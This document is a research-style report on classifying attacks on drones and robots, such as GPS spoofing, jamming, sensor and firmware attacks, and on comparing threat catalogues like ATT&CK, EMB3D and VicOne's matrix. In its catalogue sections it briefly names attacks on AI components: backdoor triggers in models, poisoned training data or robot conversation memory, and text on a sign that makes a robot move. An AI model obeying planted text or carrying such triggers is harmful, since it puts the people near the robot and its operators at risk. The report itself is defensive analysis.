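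Grofsky's sample report covers a drone rental company with a ground control station and cloud storage. The tool mapped 10 of the 13 threats in the report (77%) to a technique and listed the other three as "Unknown". Across all 15 of Grofsky's case studies, it mapped 85.4% of threats.

ATT&CK covers all three unmapped threats. One is data exposed in unsecured cloud storage, for which the Enterprise matrix has Data from Cloud Storage (T1530). Another is a firmware flaw that crashes drones, which resembles Application or System Exploitation (T1499.004), a form of denial of service. The third is a Linux kernel flaw that gives an attacker control, and the obvious entry for it is Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068). At least one of the "Unknown" results still includes the internal identifier of an ATT&CK entry, so the tool may have picked a technique and then failed to look up its name.

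GPS spoofing has no good entry but was assigned Adversary-in-the-Middle (T1557), a worse match than either Transmitted Data Manipulation (T1565.002) or the ICS entry. Satellites broadcast their signals and the drone never replies, so there is no exchange for an attacker to get in the middle of. Another threat is labelled T1493, which MITRE replaced with T1565.002 in 2020.

The 85.4% appears to measure how often the tool returned a technique, since Grofsky divides threats into mapped and unmapped ones. On that measure, the GPS label counts as a success. A reader who used the "Unknown" labels to find gaps in ATT&CK's coverage of drones would wrongly identify three and miss the GPS threat.

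The defences in the same report are better than its labels. Those against GPS spoofing include checking the position against inertial sensors or ground-based signals, authenticating the satellite signal and monitoring its quality, none of which follows from the label Adversary-in-the-Middle.

### Jamming fits better

Jamming is a cruder attack, in which a transmitter drowns the real signal in noise until the receiver can't calculate a position. MITRE's *Network Denial of Service* (2017) (T1464), in the Mobile matrix, covers attackers who "jam radio signals (e.g. Wi-Fi, cellular, GPS) around a device". MITRE lists only Android and iOS as platforms, but the description applies directly to drones. The entry has no mitigation, because MITRE considers the attack hard to prevent.

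The Enterprise techniques are a less exact match. Nagaraja and colleagues labelled jammed sensors as Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499), which mainly covers overloading or crashing a computer's services.

If the attacker jams the operator's radio link instead of GPS, a useful defence from the ICS matrix is an Out-of-Band Communications Channel (M0810). MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* recommends it as a second way of getting critical reports to operators. For a drone, this could be a mobile-phone connection alongside the normal radio.

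GPS jamming does not always come from an attacker. DroneXL's *How Counter-Drone Jamming Can Ground Your Legal Flight, Even Miles Away* warns that systems meant to stop illegal drones near airports and prisons also cut off GPS for pilots with permission to fly. An incident report that labels every loss of GPS as T1464 would sometimes record a prison's protection of its airspace as an attack.

Spoofing is generally more disruptive than jamming, according to Felux and colleagues. A jammed receiver gives no position, so the drone can detect that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed receiver gives a wrong position, which can corrupt the one that the navigation system calculates from several sources. The effects can also outlast the attack. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in summer 2024, and 10% still had severely reduced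 navigation performance when they reached the ocean.

### Three defences and their numbers

A drone can detect false GPS signals by comparing several sensors. If GPS shows a sudden jump of two kilometres while the accelerometers show steady flight, the drone should distrust GPS. Felux and colleagues report that most passenger aircraft detect spoofing and exclude GPS when calculating their position. Smaller aircraft that rely on GPS alone cannot do this.

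The comparison is only as reliable as the second sensor. Inertial sensors drift, so an attacker who shifts the false position slowly enough may stay within the expected error. An attacker could also use sound to falsify the inertial readings. Defences for cameras and lidar are less mature. Sabouri rates protections for robots' communications at 7 to 9 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which means they are in use in the field, but rates most defences for perception at 3 to 5, which means they are still largely experimental.

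ATT&CK has no mitigation specifically for comparing readings from different sensors. The ICS mitigation Validate Program Inputs (M0818) would cover rejecting a position the drone could not have reached, but MITRE does not list it under Spoof Reporting Message.

**Authenticated satellite signals.** Galileo, the European satellite system, now adds a cryptographic proof to its navigation messages so that a suitable receiver can reject forged ones. Ordinary civilian GPS does not. The nearest ATT&CK mitigation is Communication Authenticity (M0802). MITRE lists it under Reporting Message, which is a good reason to classify false GPS signals there rather than under Transmitted Data Manipulation. A drone owner can buy a receiver that checks Galileo's proof, if the flight controller supports it. An attacker who records real signals and rebroadcasts them may still succeed, because the proof verifies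 who wrote the message but not the route it took.

**Fail-safe landing.** Drones commonly have emergency procedures for recovering the flight or landing as safely as possible around people and buildings. These work well against jamming, which the drone can notice, but against spoofing they need one of the other two defences to detect the attack first. The procedure must also avoid GPS, because a spoofed drone that tries to return home will fly to the wrong place. A slow descent guided by barometer and camera is safer, though not over a motorway or a lake. M0818 is again the closest ATT&CK mitigation, but a drone has no safe state to enter until it has landed.

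| Defence | Against false GPS | Against jamming | Mitigation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare several sensors | Yes, if the others are independent | Keeps the drone flying for a while | None specific in ATT&CK; AML.M0009 in ATLAS |
| Authenticated satellite signals | Yes, against most forgeries | No | M0802, ICS |
| Fail-safe landing | Only after the drone detects the false signal | Yes | None specific; M0818, ICS, comes nearest |

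### Is this electronic warfare instead?

Spoofing is arguably outside ATT&CK's scope. Defense News calls it a form of electronic warfare, and a UN researcher in Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* points out that armed forces have fought over radio signals since the early 20th century. A spoofer does not break into a computer, so a company's security team has no logs to search and no account to lock. The useful defences come from receiver makers, satellite operators and the authorities that police radio transmissions.

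This explains the missing entry better than the evidence rule does, because the Baltic cases involve a real adversary and real damage.

However, MITRE has not kept strictly to that boundary. The Mobile matrix includes GPS jamming, and the ICS matrix includes the Łódź tram attack and the false radio messages at Maroochy. It is hard to see why the catalogue should include GPS jamming but not GPS spoofing. Spoofing is also no longer only a military matter. Felux and colleagues note that commercial products and open-source software have made it cheap and easy. If spoofing makes an inspection drone fly into a power line, the operator needs a way to record the cause, whoever sent the signal.

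The stronger argument for a new entry is that comparing sensor readings, a defence against GPS spoofing, is not listed under any of the candidate techniques. GPS spoofing therefore passes Strom and colleagues' test for a separate technique. Until MITRE adds one, "no entry" is a more useful label than T1557 or T1565.002, which point defenders towards encrypting their own traffic.

| Attack step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
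|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast a false GPS signal | Data Manipulation: Transmitted Data Manipulation (T1565.002), Enterprise | Strained | Encrypt Sensitive Information (M1041) | No |
| Broadcast a false GPS signal | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002), ICS | Strained | Communication Authenticity (M0802), among others | Only with a receiver that checks Galileo's proof |
| Broadcast a false GPS signal | Adversary-in-the-Middle (T1557), Enterprise | None | Encrypt Sensitive Information (M1041), among others | No |
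| Add false lidar points | No entry; AML.T0041 in ATLAS comes nearest | None | None in ATT&CK; AML.M0009 in ATLAS | Only if the drone can combine other sensors |
| Aim sound at the gyroscope | No entry | None | None | Hardly; shielding has to come from the maker |
| Jam GPS or the control link | Network Denial of Service (T1464), Mobile | Direct | None | Nothing listed; fail-safe landing and a second link work |

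## Attack and defence catalogues made for robots

University researchers, a security company and MITRE itself have published catalogues that cover some of what ATT&CK leaves out. For example, ATT&CK has no entry for attacking a drone's gyroscope with sound, but a catalogue of attacks on humanoid robots does, and it lists shielding and signal filtering as defences. The catalogues differ widely in the evidence needed for an entry and in whether an owner or only a maker could use them.

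### A matrix for humanoids

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, searched four research databases for security studies of humanoid, social and service robots. They found 530 papers and kept 89. From these they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences and sorted them into seven layers of a humanoid.

| Layer | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Install altered firmware |
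| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Add false lidar points |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Delay the balance software |
| Middleware (messages between programs) | 4 | 4 | Pose as one of the robot's own programs |
| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | Hide a trigger in an AI model |
| Application | 5 | 5 | Control the robot through an interface without a login |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Exploit people's trust in the robot |

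Some of these attacks make little sense on an office computer. In one experiment, delays of a few microseconds made a small research humanoid fall over because its balance software, which runs 1,000 times a second, missed its deadlines. In another, SoftBank's social robot Pepper followed people into secure areas and persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device, and a hacked robot could do the same for an attacker.

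Surve and colleagues know of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid, so their catalogue relies on experiments, many of them on other machines. They reason that a humanoid with the same component would be vulnerable too. This is a fair inference for lidar, which works in much the same way on a car and a humanoid. It is weaker for an experiment in which researchers sabotaged the design file of a 3D-printed drone propeller, from which humanoid makers can learn little more than to beware of tampered parts.

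### How the humanoid matrix produces a score

The 39 attacks and 35 defences form a matrix of 1,365 cells. Each cell holds a rating of how well one defence works against one attack, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete protection) in steps of 0.25. To score a particular robot, Surve and colleagues multiply each rating by how fully the robot implements the defence, which they rate on the same five-point scale.

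They do not print the individual ratings, so this example uses invented values. The attack is altered firmware and the defence is secure boot, which lets a robot start only software its maker has signed.

1. The attack has a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, which means "safety-critical" on their scale. Its severity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
2. Secure boot rates 0.75 against altered firmware, but the robot implements it only partially (0.5). The cell's value for this robot is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.
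3. The robot also has a casing that reveals tampering, worth 0.25 against this attack. The two defences together cover 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.53 of the attack.
4. The robot's score is the average coverage of all the attacks that apply to it, weighted by severity.

Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. Unitree's G1 EDU scored 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%.

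The severity weights probably affect these scores less than the other judgements do, because adjusting one weight barely changes an average over dozens of attacks. The implementation ratings matter more. In the example, raising secure boot from "partial" to "near-complete" increases the coverage from 53% to 67%. Surve and colleagues based these ratings on datasheets, official documentation and an assumed standard deployment, so a maker that describes its defences well may outscore one that has the same defences but doesn't document them. Datasheets also wouldn't have revealed the memory error that UniBLEed exploits on the G1 EDU.

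The rule for combining defences also favours robots with many weak ones. Ten defences rated 0.25, each half implemented, give a combined coverage of 74%. The formula assumes defences fail independently, but an attacker with root access may be able to switch off several at once.

To test the scores, Surve and colleagues recalculated them 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. The margins were only 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points. But random errors largely cancel out over so many cells, so this test can't detect a consistent bias. If the ratings were all 25% too generous, coverage in the example would fall from 53% to 42%.

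They warn against using the scores to rank dissimilar robots, because a simpler robot can score higher just by lacking vulnerable parts. In their analysis of how an attack spreads between layers, one path through Digit has a risk of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.078 for a path through Pepper, even though Digit's overall score is twice as high. Digit's score of 79.5% therefore doesn't mean that it would stop about 80% of attacks.

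The list of defences is more useful than the percentages. It includes comparing readings from different sensors, a defence that ATT&CK lacks. Most of the defences are for robot makers to implement. Surve and colleagues found few tested defences against attacks that work through speech, gestures and trust.

### An ATT&CK-style matrix for aircraft

Habler, Bitton and Shabtai (2022), in *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems*, kept ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques but wrote new entries for aircraft. They chose this structure because it presents an attack as a sequence of steps and shows which systems and connections need better protection.

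Their matrix has nine tactics, most with familiar names such as Initial Access and Lateral Movement. It adds Impair Supporting Communication, which covers cutting an aircraft off from ground stations, satellites or its airline. This tactic would also suit a drone that depends on satellites or a robot that depends on its maker's cloud. Their list of known attacks includes false GPS signals, which fit ATT&CK badly.

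Habler and colleagues could not name any groups that had attacked aircraft systems, so their procedure examples are academic and industry demonstrations. They also borrowed several Enterprise techniques for hiding from investigators, but acknowledged there was no evidence that anyone had used them on an aircraft.

One of their two worked cases is an attack that the security researcher Hugo Teso demonstrated in a laboratory. Teso bought a flight management system and a unit for ACARS, a text-message link between aircraft and the ground, on eBay, then used crafted ACARS messages to plant software that could control the flight management system. Habler and colleagues map the attack to all nine tactics, but some of the mappings fit less well than others. They list Teso's continued transmission under Persistence, which in ATT&CK means keeping access through events such as a restart. An attacker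 who has to keep transmitting may lose access when they switch off the radio.

The matrix also lists no mitigations, so a drone operator could use it to name an attack but would have to look elsewhere for a defence.

### VicOne's Robot Threat Matrix

VicOne, the security company that helped build the Robotic Hacking Community's database of flaws, has a matrix of its own. VicOne's *AI 機器人資安風險與其防護* (2025), a Chinese-language white paper on the security of AI robots, contains version 1.1. VicOne kept ATT&CK's tactics from Initial Access to Exfiltration and added three:

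- AI Model Manipulation, such as poisoning training data or a robot's memory of conversations
- Manipulate Perception, which includes attacks on sensors
- Affect Robot Function, for the attack's effect on the machine, such as altered messages on its internal wiring

An analyst can therefore record a stolen password, a false sensor signal and the robot's resulting movement in one table, without switching between ATT&CK and ATLAS. The order of the columns is less convincing, because VicOne puts AI Model Manipulation and Manipulate Perception before Initial Access, as preparation for a break-in. A false GPS signal can be the whole attack, and an attacker may poison a robot's memory only after getting in.

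VicOne also suggests defences for groups of tactics, including filtering ultrasound out of the microphone signal, giving each robot its own credentials, asking a person to confirm dangerous actions, and limiting joint force. Separate credentials would have helped protect the Hookii lawnmowers, which all shared one set.

The matrix is part of a vendor's marketing. The white paper explains it in about two pages, without the full definitions or records of who has used each technique that ATT&CK provides. VicOne predicts large-scale attacks on robots within a few years, and it has a commercial interest in that forecast. VicOne's *Safe, Predictable Robot Behavior Starts With Securing Every Layer*, an English slide summary, advertises a "Complete AI Robotic ATT&M Matrix" but doesn't show it. A robot maker could reasonably use the matrix as a checklist, but it would be a poor basis for a shared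 standard unless VicOne published the definitions and the evidence for each entry.

### Turning CAPEC entries into checks on a design

An attack catalogue does not show which of its attacks would work on a particular robot. *From Attack Tree to Model Checker* (Hussain, Dennis and colleagues, 2026), a research preview, describes a method being developed to work this out. The method starts from CAPEC, MITRE's list of attack patterns. Many CAPEC entries state what an attacker needs beforehand and what happens if the attack succeeds, so an analyst can rewrite them as logical rules.

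Their example is a satellite that uses a camera to dock with another spacecraft. The CAPEC pattern is Content Spoofing, and the rule has three conditions:

1. The attacker can alter a piece of information.
2. A certain channel carries that information.
3. Nothing authenticates the channel.

If all three conditions hold, the attacker can falsify the information. For the satellite, the analyst enters its estimate of its position and orientation relative to the other spacecraft as the information, and the camera feed as the channel. In a design without protection, all three conditions hold and the attack applies. If the designers authenticate the camera feed, the third condition fails, and the tool reports that this control blocked the attack.

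The tool also turns the rule into a model of an attacker. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of events in the combined model of attacker and satellite. If it finds one that leads to the forbidden outcome, it prints the steps. A designer could run this check before anyone builds the machine, which no ATT&CK mapping offers.

Of CAPEC's 558 current patterns, 349 (62.5%) have the two fields that a rule needs. Some of these still don't work as simple rules. For instance, whether an attacker can force two programs to wait for each other forever depends on how the system runs, not on a fixed list of its features. An analyst also has to describe the system by hand and confirm each match between an attack and a pattern.

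Hussain and colleagues report an attack as "blocked" under a given description of the system and never call the system secure, because a missing fact can make an attack look impossible. This caution matters especially for robots. Authenticating the camera feed blocks an attacker who alters the images in transit, but not one who shines a laser into the lens or holds up a false picture. The analyst would need a separate rule for those attacks. Hussain and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method, and their published example is a satellite rather than a robot that works near people.

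### EMB3D and the parts inside the robot

MITRE also maintains EMB3D, a threat model for embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment, including robots. MITRE (2024) released the full version in October 2024 and updated it in June 2026. *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) names autonomous systems and drones among the technologies the model covers.

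ATT&CK is organised by the attacker's aims, while EMB3D is organised by the device's parts and features, which fall into four groups: hardware, system software such as firmware, application software, and networking. A user ticks the features a device has, and EMB3D lists the threats linked to each one. These features would include the debugging connection through which tokay0 read the certificate on a Shark vacuum, and the process for installing firmware updates on a G1. ATT&CK also has some entries on altered firmware.

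EMB3D also accepts more kinds of evidence. Hahn and colleagues give each threat one of four levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Observed adversarial technique | Attackers have used it, often with a link to the ATT&CK entry |
| Known exploitable weakness | Attackers have exploited this type of weakness |
| Proof of concept | Researchers have shown that it works |
| Theoretic | Someone has only described it |

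A laboratory attack on a robot could therefore have an entry without anyone mistaking it for a real incident.

EMB3D includes only defences that the maker can build into the device. Hahn and colleagues explicitly say that advising owners to isolate a device on the network is not an adequate mitigation, because owners may lack the knowledge or money to do it. They sort the defences into three tiers: those already common on similar devices, those proven in other sectors such as mobile phones, and those still close to research. The focus on built-in defences suits household robots, because their owners can apply few of ATT&CK's mitigations but can ask before buying whether a robot has a feature such as secure boot, which they can't install themselves.

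EMB3D has two large gaps for robots. None of its four main groups covers sensors or motors, so it has no obvious place for a false lidar point or a dangerous movement. It also covers only the device, so it would have missed the main fault in the Romo and Shark cases, which was in the makers' cloud rules.

| Catalogue | Organised by | Evidence | Defences | Main limit for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
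| Humanoid matrix (Surve and colleagues) | Layers of the robot | Published experiments, many on other machines | 35, mostly for makers | Scores depend on unpublished ratings |
| Aviation matrix (Habler and colleagues) | Attacker's aims | Published demonstrations | None | Written for aircraft with crews |
| Robot Threat Matrix (VicOne) | Attacker's aims | Not given for each entry | Examples for groups of tactics | Brief, and part of a vendor's marketing |
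| CAPEC method (Hussain and colleagues) | Conditions an attack needs | CAPEC patterns | Any that the analyst describes | Not yet evaluated |
| EMB3D (Hahn and colleagues) | Parts of the device | Four levels, from observed to theoretical | Built into the device, in three tiers | No main group for sensors or motors |

### Combine, extend or write a new one

Nagaraja and colleagues combine ATT&CK, ATLAS and the OWASP list in their analysis of a ground robot. The best argument for this approach is that it works now. Other people maintain the catalogues, and anyone can look up an entry by its number. A shared vocabulary also lets organisations pool their findings, which would be harder if each described incidents in its own terms. Guru and colleagues, for example, mapped misuse of Anthropic's models to ATT&CK and contributed some of their results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

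Combining catalogues does not fill the gaps between them, though. No entry covers the step where text on a sign makes a robot move, and similar attacks can be listed in different catalogues, as false GPS signals and false lidar points were.

One argument for extending ATT&CK is that much of it already fits, so few new entries might be needed. In *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (2024), Giaretta and Loutfi argue that robots have a lot in common with industrial control systems (ICS), partly because many robots work in factories, and they apply ICS tactics to the parts of a single robot. For connected cars, VicOne's *What is automotive attack mapping?* lists only seven techniques that ATT&CK lacks, including attacks on driver-assistance sensors and false messages on the car's internal network.

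MITRE's requirement that attacks be observed is an obstacle to adding robot attacks to ATT&CK, because recorded attacks on robots are rare. The rule usefully keeps ATT&CK from filling up with attacks that nobody uses, but for robots it could delay an entry until someone has been hurt. Records may also be rare partly because people seldom check robots for intruders.

Researchers can extend ATT&CK unofficially, as Habler and colleagues did, but security software that sorts alerts by ATT&CK technique won't recognise the new entries because they have no MITRE numbers.

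The argument for a separate catalogue is that robots differ from other computers in ways that affect every entry. Surve and colleagues point out that strangers can walk up to a humanoid, and that its control software often has less than 10 milliseconds to react. A detector that takes a few seconds may be fast enough for an office network, but a robot could fall in that time. A new catalogue could also list injury as an effect of an attack, which ATT&CK doesn't.

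MITRE keeps revising ATT&CK, but a robot catalogue published in a research paper stays as it was. The humanoid matrix, for example, predates UniBLEed. Several competing robot catalogues would also leave defenders without a common vocabulary.

Compatibility with existing security tools matters most in factories, which have networks to monitor and staff to read the alerts. It matters much less for a robot vacuum or a G1, because the owner usually can't install such tools on it. For those robots, a label that helps people find the right defence is more useful than one that security software recognises.

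The best course is probably to combine the existing catalogues now, including the ICS matrix and EMB3D, and to write a companion catalogue for what they don't cover. The companion should use ATT&CK's tactics and EMB3D's four levels of evidence, so that it can include laboratory attacks without presenting them as real ones. MITRE would be the natural publisher because it already maintains ATT&CK, ATLAS and EMB3D. Entries could move into ATT&CK once attackers use the techniques. GPS spoofing could move first, because drones have already crossed into NATO countries amid heavy spoofing. The sound attack on gyroscopes would stay at the "proof of concept" level.
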